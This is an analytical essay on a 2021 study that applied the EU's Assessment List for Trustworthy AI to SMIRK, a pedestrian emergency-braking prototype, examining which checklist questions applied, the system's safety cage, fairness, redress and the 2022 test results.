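# Applying the EU Assessment List for Trustworthy AI to a driver-assistance system: the 2021 study by Markus Borg and colleagues

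## The checklist, the braking system and the method of the study

The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI, is a voluntary checklist that organisations use to assess their own AI systems. A European Commission expert group published it in July 2020. Within a year Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, tried it on SMIRK, a system then under development that brakes a car when a pedestrian is in its path. They asked how far a general checklist suits the development of driver-assistance systems (systems that help a human driver, who stays responsible for the car) and what design would make SMIRK trustworthy by the checklist's standard.

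Borg and colleagues found that most of ALTAI applies. The main exceptions were questions about direct contact between an AI system and its user, since a driver-assistance system interacts mostly with the rest of the car, and questions about society and the environment, which they thought too broad for one supplier. They also concluded that SMIRK could be made compliant, with most of the work in technical robustness and safety, where the car industry already had standards or was writing them.

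### Where ALTAI came from

In 2018 the European Commission launched an AI strategy and appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI-HLEG), 52 people from universities, industry and civil society. The group presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, set out four ethical principles and seven requirements for it, and include a first draft of an assessment list. They give no advice on the "lawful" part, and the Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* adds that neither the Guidelines nor the list creates legal obligations. An organisation can therefore complete the whole list without showing that it obeys the law.

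The group piloted the draft from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment*. Some filled in online questionnaires and others sent examples of good practice through the European AI Alliance, a Commission forum. The group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies, according to DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*. The website of the finished tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lists the resulting changes. The group shortened the list, made the wording consistent, let earlier answers determine later questions and separated legal obligations from recommendations. It also tried to remove overlaps, but Borg and colleagues were still finding duplicates a year later.

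The final list appeared on 17 July 2020 as a PDF and a prototype web tool. It remains voluntary. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that the EU's later AI Act refers to the Guidelines in its preamble. Recital 165 encourages providers, including those of high-risk systems, to voluntarily adopt further requirements inspired by the Guidelines.

ALTAI has one section for each of the seven requirements:

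1. Human agency and oversight: the organisation explains how people can make informed decisions and supervise the system. They may intervene in every decision (human-in-the-loop), intervene during design and then monitor the system (human-on-the-loop), or oversee it broadly with the power to switch it off (human-in-command).
2. Technical robustness and safety: it shows that the system resists attack, works accurately and reliably, and has a fallback for when it fails.
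3. Privacy and data governance: it shows that it protects personal data and controls both the quality of its data and access to them.
4. Transparency: it shows that it can trace an output back to the data and model behind it, explain that output, and tell users what the system is and where its limits lie.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it looks for unfair bias in data and algorithms, makes the system accessible to people with disabilities and involves those whom the system affects.
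6. Societal and environmental well-being: it considers effects on the environment, on work and skills, and on society and democracy.
7. Accountability: it makes the system open to independent audit, manages the risks and provides redress for people who suffer harm.

The sections differ greatly in length. Technical robustness and safety has the most questions, followed by fairness. *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) reproduces questions from the checklist. Typical ones are whether the organisation has defined risk levels for each use of the system and whether it has a "stop" button or procedure for aborting an operation safely.

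The group advises organisations to answer the checklist as a mixed team of developers, data scientists, procurement and legal staff, managers and the people who will work with the system. It also wants them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment first. Its suggested questions for that assessment, in *Fundamental Rights*, cover discrimination, the rights of the child, privacy, and freedom of expression and assembly. The method Borg and colleagues describe does not include this assessment.

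Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, explain that the user rates the organisation from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate") at the end of each section of the web tool. The tool then draws a spider diagram with one axis per requirement and generates a list of recommendations. The results are confidential, and the group states in *How to complete ALTAI* that it does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements. The user also cannot see how much each answer counts towards the diagram, which Radclyffe and colleagues criticise. Borg and colleagues report no scores. They marked some questions as not applicable and answered the others in prose, which is more informative than a diagram for anyone who wants to know whether the questions make sense.

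### Suppliers, carmakers and safety standards

A chain of companies makes each car, but ALTAI addresses "the organisation", as though one body built the system, sold it and answered for it. Borg and colleagues describe three tiers of suppliers below the carmaker. Tier 3 suppliers deliver raw materials and basic standard parts. Tier 2 suppliers make components, often for other industries as well, and typically not to automotive grade. Tier 1 suppliers build complete modules and systems and sell them directly to carmakers, usually with close ties to only one or two. The industry's special quality and safety standards begin to apply at Tier 1. The carmaker, or original equipment manufacturer (OEM), integrates everything into a vehicle and decides, among other things, what the driver sees on the dashboard.

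Tier 1 suppliers make driver-assistance systems, so the study imagines one, Company X, developing SMIRK to order for a large carmaker. Borg and colleagues expected assessments like ALTAI to become a condition of doing business with carmakers, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to fill in a voluntary form. They give no evidence that any carmaker had asked for such an assessment.

A Tier 1 supplier already works under ISO 26262, the standard for hazards that arise when a car's electronics malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, the probability of exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. The supplier also prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably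 safe.

Much of the rigour in ISO 26262 consists of checks on source code, which work poorly for trained neural networks. In a code review, engineers read the program and look for mistakes in its logic. A network's behaviour depends on its numerical weights, which nobody can review by reading, and a large network has hundreds of millions of them. Code coverage is the share of a program that the tests have run. Since every image passes through much the same arithmetic, tests can run all of a network's code and still reveal almost nothing about which pedestrians it will miss. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held workshops with Swedish automotive experts, who confirmed that the standard was a bad match for the technology.

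Some of ISO 26262 still applies to machine learning. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) sorted the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual software units by whether they apply to a trained model. Testing at boundary values does, because the tester needs only inputs and outputs. A code walk-through needs adapting, and a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network.

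Salay and colleagues found a deeper problem in the standard's assumption that engineers can specify a component completely and then verify the result against the specification. No one can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, so developers use a training set instead. Training sets are always incomplete, and the dangerous cases are often the rarest. They suggested requiring partial specifications, such as a rule that discards any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall.

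ISO 21448 covers one kind of hazard that ISO 26262 leaves out, in which a function works as built but is insufficient. For example, a detector with no fault may fail to recognise someone in an unusual posture. In 2021 ISO 21448 was still a candidate standard, and the SMIRK developers followed a preliminary version from 2019. One of its central concepts is the operational design domain (ODD), the road, speed, weather and traffic conditions in which a function is designed to work. Without a defined ODD, nobody can tell whether the training data are adequate or when the system should not act.

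### How SMIRK was meant to work

SMIRK is an open-source research prototype. Its developers reused the architecture of PeVi, an earlier system that uses radar and a camera to warn the driver of pedestrians ahead, and added automatic emergency braking. In the 2021 plan, the software consists of Python code and YOLOv3, a neural network that finds objects in images.

SMIRK first uses its radar to estimate the time to collision, which is roughly the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. If this falls below four seconds, or about 56 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, SMIRK sends a camera image to YOLOv3. If the network detects a pedestrian, SMIRK brakes.

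Another check, called the safety cage, rejects camera input unlike the training data before it can trigger the brakes. It combines a trained anomaly detector with hand-written rules, such as rules for detecting violations of the laws of physics. When it rejects an image, SMIRK disregards the network's output and requests that the driver take over.

SMIRK can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for one who is not there, which the developers call braking for ghosts. At a hazard workshop, they judged ghost braking to be the main danger. If SMIRK misses someone, the driver can still brake, whereas a sudden stop for no reason may cause a rear-end collision. This argument holds only while the driver is paying attention, but Salay and colleagues had warned that drivers grow complacent when they think the assistance is smarter than it is.

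The paper's description of SMIRK links the safety cage to missed pedestrians, but its later assessment links it to false alarms. The second reading fits the design better. SMIRK brakes only when it detects a pedestrian, so the cage can prevent braking by rejecting a detection but can never cause it. The cage can help a missed pedestrian only through the request to the driver, which comes less than four seconds before a potential collision.

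The developers work in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator that models vehicles, pedestrians, cameras and radar and also produces synthetic training images. For the assessment, Borg and colleagues laid out a roadmap of four versions, because some ALTAI answers depend on where the data come from and whether the car is online.

| Version | Operating conditions | Training data | Connection and learning |
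|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK-MVP (minimum viable product) | Straight road, perfect conditions, a single pedestrian | Synthetic only | No connection |
| SMIRK-Local (1.0) | Curves, slopes, varied weather and scenery, several pedestrians | Synthetic and real | No connection needed |
| SMIRK-Remote (2.0) | As in Local | Synthetic and real, with more collected on the road | Cars upload data nightly; Company X retrains the network and sends out updates |
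| SMIRK-Federated (3.0) | As in Remote | As in Remote | Each car also retrains its own network nightly and shares the updates with the fleet |

The distinction is needed for privacy, for example. The MVP was trained only on simulated people, so it has no personal data to protect, while every later version relies on images of real streets that include people's faces. The developers chose federated learning for the last version to protect privacy. This technique lets cars pool what their networks have learned by exchanging network updates.

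### How the authors carried out the assessment

Borg and his seven co-authors came from RISE (Sweden's state research institute), Lund University and the Gothenburg company Infotiv. They presented the paper on 4 June 2021 at SEthics, a workshop on ethics in software engineering attached to that year's International Conference on Software Engineering. A competence fund at Lund University's Helsingborg campus paid for the work, with support from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova and the European research programme ECSEL. The Vinnova money came through SMILE III, the successor to the project behind the 2018 workshops. SMIRK has a safety cage and testing in simulation, both of which were among that earlier project's recommendations.

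All eight authors read the Ethics Guidelines and took part in workshops within the SMIRK project before starting the assessment. Two Lund students, Linus Christensson and Fredrik Olsson, studied ALTAI and SMIRK's documentation and drafted an assessment. Markus Borg and Joshua Bronson of RISE refined it with them over several rounds, adding an explicit ethical perspective. Four engineers at Infotiv (Olof Lennartsson, Elias Sonnsjö, Hamid Ebadi and Martin Karsberg) then reviewed the result from an industrial point of view. For each requirement, the team first decided which questions do not apply to driver assistance in general, then answered the rest for SMIRK.

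The team covered ethics, industrial economics, software engineering, testing and automotive engineering, a wider range than most development projects could assemble to fill in a voluntary form. It included no one from a carmaker, although many of the answers assign work to the carmaker. The team also mentions no legal expertise, although the expert group recommends it.

Borg and colleagues accurately call their work an "illustrative case study". It covers one system, which was unfinished at the time, so many of the checklist answers describe intentions. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the safety case for the system's pedestrian detector only a year later, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*.

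Company X makes the answers even harder to weigh. Borg and colleagues write in the present tense that it has a data protection officer, fairness training for all employees and a privacy certificate, but these are all invented. They are a useful sketch of what a conscientious supplier might do, but they cannot show what those measures would cost or whether a real supplier would find ALTAI worth the effort.

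Borg and colleagues were also assessing their own project. ALTAI is designed for self-assessment, so the study tests it under realistic conditions, but it has the weakness that Radclyffe and colleagues see in any self-assessment, which is that people judge their own work. For example, people who have designed a safety cage will tend to see it as an adequate answer to the checklist's questions.

Borg and colleagues call the outcome of the Infotiv review a "validated assessment", but the engineers reviewed answers that four colleagues had already agreed on, and the paper does not record what the engineers changed. If the students, researchers and engineers had each judged every question separately, Borg and colleagues could have counted the disagreements about whether each question applied. Frequent disagreement over a question would have suggested that its wording was unclear, which would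 help anyone revising the list.

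## Which questions applied to driver assistance and which did not

Borg and colleagues call ALTAI "largely applicable" to driver assistance but don't say how much of it applies. By a count of their question numbers, they kept 51 of the checklist's 69 main questions and ruled out 18, or about a quarter.

| Requirement | Main questions | Kept | Ruled out | Subject of the excluded questions | Reason for the verdict |
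|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 11 | 8 | 3 (1.2, 1.5, 1.6) | Mistaking the system for a human; simulated social interaction; attachment, addiction and manipulation | The system interacts with the rest of the car and offers no social interaction |
| Technical robustness and safety | 21 | 21 | 0 | None | Robustness and safety are central to driver assistance |
| Privacy and data governance | 6 | 6 | 0 | None | Cameras record personal data |
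| Transparency | 5 | 3 | 2 (4.4, 4.5) | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and what its purpose and limits are | The carmaker communicates with the driver |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | 6 | 4 (5.6–5.9) | Accessibility, universal design, impact on users and others | The carmaker designs the interface |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 8 | 0 | 8 (6.1–6.8) | Environment, work and skills, society and democracy | Effects are marginal and indirect |
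| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 1 (7.8) | Redress | The driver remains responsible |
| Total | 69 | 51 | 18 | | |

These figures come from the ranges of question numbers in the paper, which gives no totals. They exclude sub-questions, which the paper numbers inconsistently. For example, the transparency section ends at 4.5.1 in one sentence and at 4.5.3 in another. A later report that applies ALTAI to self-driving cars supports the count. *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, by Fernández Llorca and Gómez, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre in December 2021, lists 70 criteria from the checklist, or 69 without a repeated one about users who mistake an AI system for a human.

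All 21 questions in the section on technical robustness and safety applied, which raises the overall share of applicable questions. In the other six sections, Borg and colleagues ruled out 18 of 48 questions, or three in eight.

Leaving questions out is a legitimate use of the checklist if each exclusion has a good reason. The High-Level Expert Group on AI lets organisations choose the elements relevant to their system and sector, and add others as they see fit.

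### Contact with the driver

Nine of the 18 exclusions concern interaction between the system and its user. A driver could not cope with separate messages from all the subsystems in a modern car, so the carmaker combines the messages into one interface, for example through dashboard lights.

This reasoning covers two different situations. For four of the questions (1.2, 1.5, 1.6 and 4.4), nobody in the supply chain has much to answer, because they concern risks that an emergency brake does not pose, such as drivers mistaking it for a human or becoming addicted to it. The other five (4.5 and 5.6 to 5.9) do need an answer, which Borg and colleagues expect the carmaker to give. If suppliers mark both kinds "not applicable", a carmaker that collects their forms cannot tell which questions it still has to answer.

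Borg and colleagues were inconsistent about which questions they excluded. They kept the question about over-reliance (1.3), although the carmaker decides how to show the driver whether SMIRK is ready to act. They also kept the questions about explaining the system's output, because courts, insurers and government agencies may need an explanation even if the driver rarely does. Yet they excluded the question about telling users the system's limits (4.5). Drivers who do not know the limits are the most likely to rely on the system too much, so questions 1.3 and 4.5 should be treated the same way.

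The reason for excluding question 5.9 fits it poorly. The question asks whether the organisation considered the system's impact on "potential end-users and/or subjects", and a sub-question covers groups who might suffer disproportionately from its outcomes. ALTAI's glossary defines a subject as anyone the system affects, so SMIRK's subjects include pedestrians, who never see the dashboard.

A driver-assistance system may detect some groups of people less reliably than others. Fernández Llorca and Gómez describe tests on a standard set of street images in which pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults and women more often than men. In tests on another set, object detectors were less precise for people with darker skin. Correcting this is mainly a job for whoever trains the network, which in the study is the supplier. Borg and colleagues cover the problem under the questions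 on bias (5.1 and 5.2), but they should have kept question 5.9 or excluded it as a repetition.

### Society and the environment

The eight questions on societal and environmental well-being make up nearly half of the exclusions, and Borg and colleagues give conflicting reasons for excluding them. In the results, they argue that driver assistance has only marginal and indirect effects on society, so none of the questions applies. In the abstract, they say that a supplier cannot tackle such questions "in isolation". The first reason implies that nobody needs to do much about these effects, while the second implies that the supplier still has a share of the work.

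The argument that driver assistance has only marginal effects is convincing for the largest issues. Borg and colleagues discuss predictions that autonomous driving will disrupt the property market and put truck drivers out of work, or that it will reduce accidents and the number of cars in use. Driver assistance may contribute to these changes, but it would be unreasonable to hold the maker of a pedestrian braking system responsible for truck drivers losing their jobs.

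The argument is much less convincing for question 6.2, on whether the organisation has ways to evaluate the environmental impact of the system's development, deployment or use. ALTAI gives energy use and carbon emissions as examples. Company X trains SMIRK's network itself, and in SMIRK-Federated the cars do some of the training too. A supplier can measure the electricity used for its own training without the carmaker's help, and can at least estimate how much the fleet will use. The total may be trivial compared with the energy that moves the cars, but the question still applies, and that finding would answer it.

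Several other questions in this section, about whether the system affects human work, could cause workers to lose skills or could harm society at large, can be answered "no". The High-Level Expert Group on AI explains that some questions in the web tool only describe the system, while others lead to recommendations. A reasoned "no" to a descriptive question gives a reviewer something to check. For lost skills, "no" may be wrong, because taxi and delivery drivers work in cars with such systems, and Salay and colleagues had warned that assistance can make drivers complacent.

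### Redress for an injured pedestrian

Question 7.8 is whether applications that can harm individuals have "redress by design" mechanisms. Borg and colleagues see no need for them, because the driver remains ultimately responsible in a car with driver assistance.

Borg and colleagues start from a common premise. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), and they place SMIRK at Level 2. Fernández Llorca and Gómez assign full responsibility for driving to the human up to Level 2. At Level 3 the human shares responsibility, and above that the human has none.

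However, ALTAI's glossary describes redress by design as building in, from the start, ways to detect, audit and correct wrong decisions "taken by a perfectly functioning system". Such decisions closely resemble the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, and they still need to be found and corrected when a driver is responsible. SMIRK was meant to log its decisions together with the camera and radar data behind them, so Borg and colleagues already had part of an answer.

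Under their verdict, an injured pedestrian has a claim against the driver. If SMIRK misses someone and the driver, who has come to trust it, brakes too late, the driver may deny fault and blame the system. The dispute would then depend on logs and a trained network that the pedestrian does not have and could not interpret. The Joint Research Centre's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) warns that victims and insurers would need the same expertise as professional auditors, which would make claims very complex and costly, and suggests shifting the burden of proof to the manufacturer. The brief concerns more automated vehicles, but a neural network is just as hard to examine when a human driver is supposed to be watching the road.

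The argument is even harder to defend for ghost braking, which SMIRK's developers considered the main danger. When a car brakes for a pedestrian who is not there and another car runs into it, the driver of the braking car has done nothing. Naming that driver as responsible does not help anyone who is hurt find out what went wrong.

*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) describes growing calls from human rights organisations, consumer groups and researchers to give redress to people affected by AI systems. Pedestrians are a clear example, since they neither bought the driver-assistance system nor agreed to its use.

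If the questions on redress, the impact on subjects and the environment (6.1 and 6.2) are counted as applicable, the number of exclusions falls from 18 to 14, or a fifth of the main questions. "Largely applicable" is therefore a fair, if anything cautious, description.

### Questions that applied but were vague

Question 5.5, on whether the organisation's definition of fairness is "commonly used", applied to the system but gave its developers little guidance. Its sub-questions cover whether the organisation considered alternatives, consulted the communities affected and measured the result. Borg and colleagues object that ALTAI calls for a definition without proposing any, and they had to write one for Company X. The glossary mentions ideas such as equity, impartiality and equal treatment, but these are too general to test a pedestrian detector against.

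The choice of a definition of fairness can change the design. Suppose a detector misses 2% of adults and 6% of children. Its developers could make it more sensitive to small figures until the two rates match, but the car might then brake more often for bins and bollards. This change would be an improvement if fairness means equal protection, but a breach if it means applying the same threshold to everyone.

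Fernández Llorca and Gómez choose equal protection. They expect regulators to require the same level of safety for all road users, even if that means treating them differently. A car might slow down for a child at the kerb but not for an adult, because the child's next move is harder to predict. This standard is specific enough to test, and it would suit driver assistance as well as autonomous driving.

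The six questions on privacy and data governance all apply because a car's cameras inevitably record faces. The footage can also reveal a person's politics or religion through clothing or buildings in the background. Borg and colleagues wanted the list to include recommended mechanisms for dealing with the problems these questions raise, and suggestions of particular data governance standards in question 3.6, which covers them.

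The complaint about mechanisms is a little harsh, since the glossary explains encryption, pseudonymisation and anonymisation. But developers lack guidance on when each is sufficient. For example, someone whose image is in the training data may ask for its erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It is unclear whether the company must also discard the network trained on that image. Borg and colleagues had to look outside ALTAI for an answer. They cite a June 2020 report by the European Parliamentary Research Service, which suggests that the company should remove the person from the dataset but may keep the trained model.

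The questions on technical robustness and safety are also broad, but here Borg and colleagues see some sense in the breadth. A safety case similarly requires developers to make their own argument that their measures are sufficient. However, automotive standards specify what kind of evidence developers must produce, and an assessor then examines it, while ALTAI has no such evidence requirements or assessor. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes the same criticism of the checklist as a whole.

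### Questions that repeated others

Repetition is most common in the section on accountability. Question 7.1 covers mechanisms that make an audit possible, such as tracing the development process, recording where the training data came from and logging what the system does. The question on traceability (4.1) already covers these examples. Borg and colleagues conclude that the two audit questions add only a third party's perspective. That perspective matters more than they suggest, because a company can keep perfect records without showing them to anyone.

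Borg and colleagues also found that the questions on risk management largely overlap with those on general safety, since managing risk is the core of safety engineering. This is fair for the questions on risk training (7.4) and on a process for outsiders to report vulnerabilities (7.7), but less so for those on outside guidance about ethical concerns (7.3) and an ethics review board (7.5), because a supplier could satisfy every safety standard without having either.

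Borg and colleagues do not mention another repetition in the checklist, which has separate questions about a reporting channel for privacy problems (3.2), for bias (5.4) and for vulnerabilities, risks or biases (7.7). Company X uses one feedback channel for both privacy and bias, which suggests that a single question would have been enough.

Their remaining example comes from security. They call the detailed questions about attacks (2.3) somewhat redundant, because question 2.2 already asks about security certification. Here the extra detail is useful. ALTAI's glossary describes three ways of attacking a machine-learning system:

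- Data poisoning plants bad examples in the training set.
- Model inversion uses access to a trained model to infer what was in its training data.
- Model evasion alters an input so that the model misreads it, although it looks normal to a human.

Evasion is the most direct threat to a pedestrian detector, because an attacker only has to change what the camera sees. But Borg and colleagues mention only poisoning and inversion in the expert audits they specify for SMIRK's certification. A developer who relied on the certificate and skipped the detailed questions could easily miss that evasion was left out.

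### The Joint Research Centre's assessment of autonomous vehicles

Fernández Llorca and Gómez found a use for every part of ALTAI, including the parts that Borg and colleagues excluded. They assessed each criterion's maturity, relevance and time horizon in autonomous driving, then made a qualitative judgement, based on a review of research, to place it in one of three categories: critical in the short term, important in the medium term, or having an impact in the long term. The scale has no "not applicable" category, so even a criterion of little importance had to be rated. Their written analysis is therefore a better basis for comparison than the ratings.

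The other study assessed whole vehicles, up to those that need no driver, whereas SMIRK is one component that brakes in an emergency. SMIRK may even belong below Level 2. Under the SAE definitions reproduced in the other study, a Level 2 system both steers and controls speed for sustained periods, while Level 0 covers a driver who does all the driving with the help of active safety systems.

This difference fully explains the disagreement about jobs. Fernández Llorca and Gómez expect no negative effect on employment up to Level 3, although drivers who must be ready to take over will need new skills. They expect job losses only at Levels 4 and 5, where the car needs no driver, and think new kinds of work will partly offset these losses. They therefore agree with Borg and colleagues about driver assistance.

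The difference between driver assistance and automated driving also explains most of the disagreement about the environment. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite estimates that efficient automated driving could cut fuel consumption by up to 20 per cent, and that driving in close convoys could save 10 to 25 per cent of energy. But roof sensors could raise consumption by up to 25 per cent, and people who cannot drive today could add up to 14 per cent to the distance travelled. They consider the overall effect too uncertain to predict. Almost none of this applies to a system that acts for a few seconds in an emergency, except that avoiding accidents also avoids traffic jams and repairs. However, the energy needed to train a network does not depend on whether the car has a driver.

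Autonomy explains less of the disagreement about accessibility. Fernández Llorca and Gómez see mobility for children, older people and people with disabilities as one of the most exciting promises of autonomous vehicles. They call the design of suitable interfaces a major challenge and say that researchers had so far explored only conceptual models. Driver assistance does not offer the same promise, because its users can already drive. But Borg and colleagues excluded accessibility because the carmaker designs the interface. By that reasoning, whether the questions apply depends on who builds which part of the car. A company that supplied pedestrian detection for driverless taxis could also exclude them, while a carmaker that developed its own emergency brake would still have to answer them.

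Autonomy explains the difference over one of the two excluded communication questions, 4.4, but not over the other, 4.5. On question 4.4, Fernández Llorca and Gómez want autonomous vehicles to carry an external marking so that other road users know that no human is driving. A car with SMIRK has a human driver and needs no such marking. Question 4.5 concerns the system's purpose and limits. Fernández Llorca and Gómez warn that people misuse a system when they underestimate its risks, and their example is over-reliance by drivers at Levels 2 and 3. They cite evidence that giving drivers the right information early changes how they perceive the risks. Such information is more useful to a driver with SMIRK, who has to know when to brake, than to a passenger in a driverless car, who can do little with it.

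## The design the checklist led to, and the system that was built

For the questions that applied, Borg and colleagues described what Company X would do. The table gives its main answers.

| Requirement | What Company X would do | Standards and laws it would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Help the carmaker show drivers when SMIRK is ready; train developers in oversight | None |
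| Technical robustness and safety | Obtain safety and security certificates; hire independent testers; retest after every retraining; supply security patches for as long as cars use SMIRK | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, UL 4600 (safety of autonomous products), ISO/SAE 21434 (car cybersecurity) |
| Privacy and data governance | Encrypt data; anonymise faces; log who opens the data, when and why | GDPR, ISO/IEC 27701 (privacy), ISO/TS 8000-150 (data quality) |
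| Transparency | Keep every version of the data; log each decision with its camera and radar input | None |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Define fairness; test for bias; involve advocacy groups | UL 4600 |
| Accountability | Bring in external safety auditors; repeat the ALTAI assessment regularly | ISO 26262 |

Certification essentially answers nine of the 21 questions on technical robustness and safety. The cybersecurity standard covers questions 2.2 to 2.5, and the safety standards cover 2.7 to 2.11. Borg and colleagues conclude that appropriate certification "would be sufficient for ALTAI", but this can only be true of safety and security. A supplier that needs these certificates anyway learns little from this part of the checklist, and more from the questions about fairness, consultation and drivers who trust the system too much.

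Some of the answers that are not based on a standard are weak. Question 1.10 is about a procedure for stopping the system safely. SMIRK has none because it decides within moments and does not wait for approval. Company X would instead train its developers in oversight, which would not help a driver whose car is already braking. Company X also has no ethics board (question 7.5) and only follows discussions in the industry.

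The answers about data are more concrete. Retraining a network on a few new images can change how it handles all the others, so Company X would run automated tests on every new network and record which data produced it. Engineers could use the logs to replay a decision and see whether the safety cage rejected the image or the network misread it. In the connected versions, they could find missed pedestrians by looking for moments when the driver braked or the car hit something. Those events wouldn't reveal ghost braking, so the driver would have to report it by button or voice.

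Data versioning would also help Company X delete a person's images on request, as the GDPR requires. Borg and colleagues add that anonymising faces supports fairness by hiding protected characteristics. But anonymisation could make bias harder to find, since testers need to know people's age or ethnicity to check whether the network misses some groups more often than others.

### Why the team feared ghost braking more

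In the 2022 safety case, Borg and colleagues use hazard ratings to explain why they judged ghost braking to be the main danger. They rate a missed pedestrian as more severe, with a high risk of death, but also as highly controllable. Ghost braking can also kill, and they rate its controllability as very low because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

Borg and colleagues do not rate exposure, the third factor in ISO 26262, or assign an integrity level. Still, another good reason for their ranking is that ghost braking is a danger SMIRK itself creates, whereas an attentive driver is no worse off when SMIRK misses a pedestrian than in a car without it.

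The 2022 requirements also confirm that the safety cage is meant to reject false positives (detections of pedestrians who are not there), not to prevent missed pedestrians. It therefore reduces ghost braking at the risk of missing more pedestrians.

### The 2022 prototype

The team built only the minimal version, SMIRK-MVP, and only for the simulator. They replaced YOLOv3 with the newer YOLOv5 and prepared the safety case with AMLAS, a University of York method that requires 34 pieces of evidence about a machine-learning component. The operational design domain is a country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 kilometres an hour and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* include 104 sequences, added later, with several pedestrians.

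There is no other traffic in this domain, so if the car brakes for something that isn't there, no other car can hit it from behind. Accepting more missed pedestrians to prevent this "ghost braking" therefore makes sense only as preparation for later versions.

The prototype also lacks much of the certification the plan relied on. RISE states on SMIRK's software page that the developers assumed compliance with ISO 26262 and that showing it was outside the project's scope. Security had low priority because ISO 21448, which the developers did follow, does not cover deliberate attacks. These limits are reasonable for a research prototype, but they mean the prototype cannot show whether certification would satisfy ALTAI.

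Borg and colleagues also changed SMIRK's automation level. They placed it at SAE Level 2 in 2021, then at Level 1 in 2022 because it brakes but does not steer. Both classifications are wrong. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), like its 2018 edition, excludes automatic emergency braking from driving automation because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. A chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists automatic emergency braking under Level 0. The error does not affect the driver's responsibility.

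### The safety cage, from question to test results

Question 2.19 covers the fallback plan, and question 2.20 is about what happens when the system produces a result with a low confidence score. The 2021 plan answers both with the safety cage, which requests that the driver take over. It leaves testing of this fallback to the safety certification.

In the prototype, the pedestrian detector gives each detection a confidence score, and SMIRK ignores any detection that scores below 0.448. It passes the rest to the safety cage, whose main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learned from the training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a set threshold, the cage rejects the detection. Hand-written rules provide a final check, for example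 that a detected pedestrian is not in the air.

The cage goes further than question 2.20 requires. A detector can be wrong yet highly confident about an object unlike anything in its training data, so its confidence score alone would not reveal the mistake.

The fallback is weaker. After a rejection, the prototype does not brake, and the driver stays in control. Borg and colleagues report no test of whether a driver would then brake in time, so the study gives no evidence that the fallback works.

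The cage also cannot support the dashboard light that was planned to prevent over-reliance (question 1.3). The light was supposed to tell the driver whether SMIRK was ready, which required the cage to detect when the car had left its operational design domain. An early version of the cage examined the whole image and showed promise at noticing nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out unfamiliar objects, so the developers restricted it to the area around a detected object. The finished cage runs only after SMIRK has detected a possible pedestrian, which is too late to warn the driver.

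Engineers from Infotiv, who took no part in developing the network, led the verification. They used 208,884 simulated images of a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training.

| Measure | Requirement | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
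| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone failed the requirement on false positives. With the cage, SMIRK met all four requirements but missed far more pedestrians. The 3.2% miss rate comes from 2,927 misses in 92,592 images. One table in the paper gives 2,972, but the other figures show that two digits were swapped.

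The false-positive rate understates the detector's need for the cage, because only 1,000 of the images show cubes or pyramids (by subtraction from the paper's totals) and nearly all the others show people. On those 1,000 images, the detector alone produced 456 false positives, and the cage removed all of them.

The remaining false positives are badly drawn boxes around real pedestrians, for whom braking would be right. They are false positives because a detection counts as correct only if the area shared by the network's box and the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

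The cage caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, where the car has the least room to stop. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly in all later images of the same encounter.

### Fairness in the data and the tests

Company X's answer to question 5.5 defines fairness as the absence of unwanted bias that systematically favours privileged groups over unprivileged ones. Borg and colleagues modelled this definition partly on that of safety as the absence of unacceptable risk. The fairness definition is hard to apply because it does not specify which bias is unwanted or what should be equal. A tester would have to add a measurable criterion, such as a maximum difference in miss rates between groups.

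Under the rest of the plan, Company X would collect images that reflect the EU population, check them against the user groups listed in UL 4600 and test the network with IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. It would also involve groups representing older people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children.

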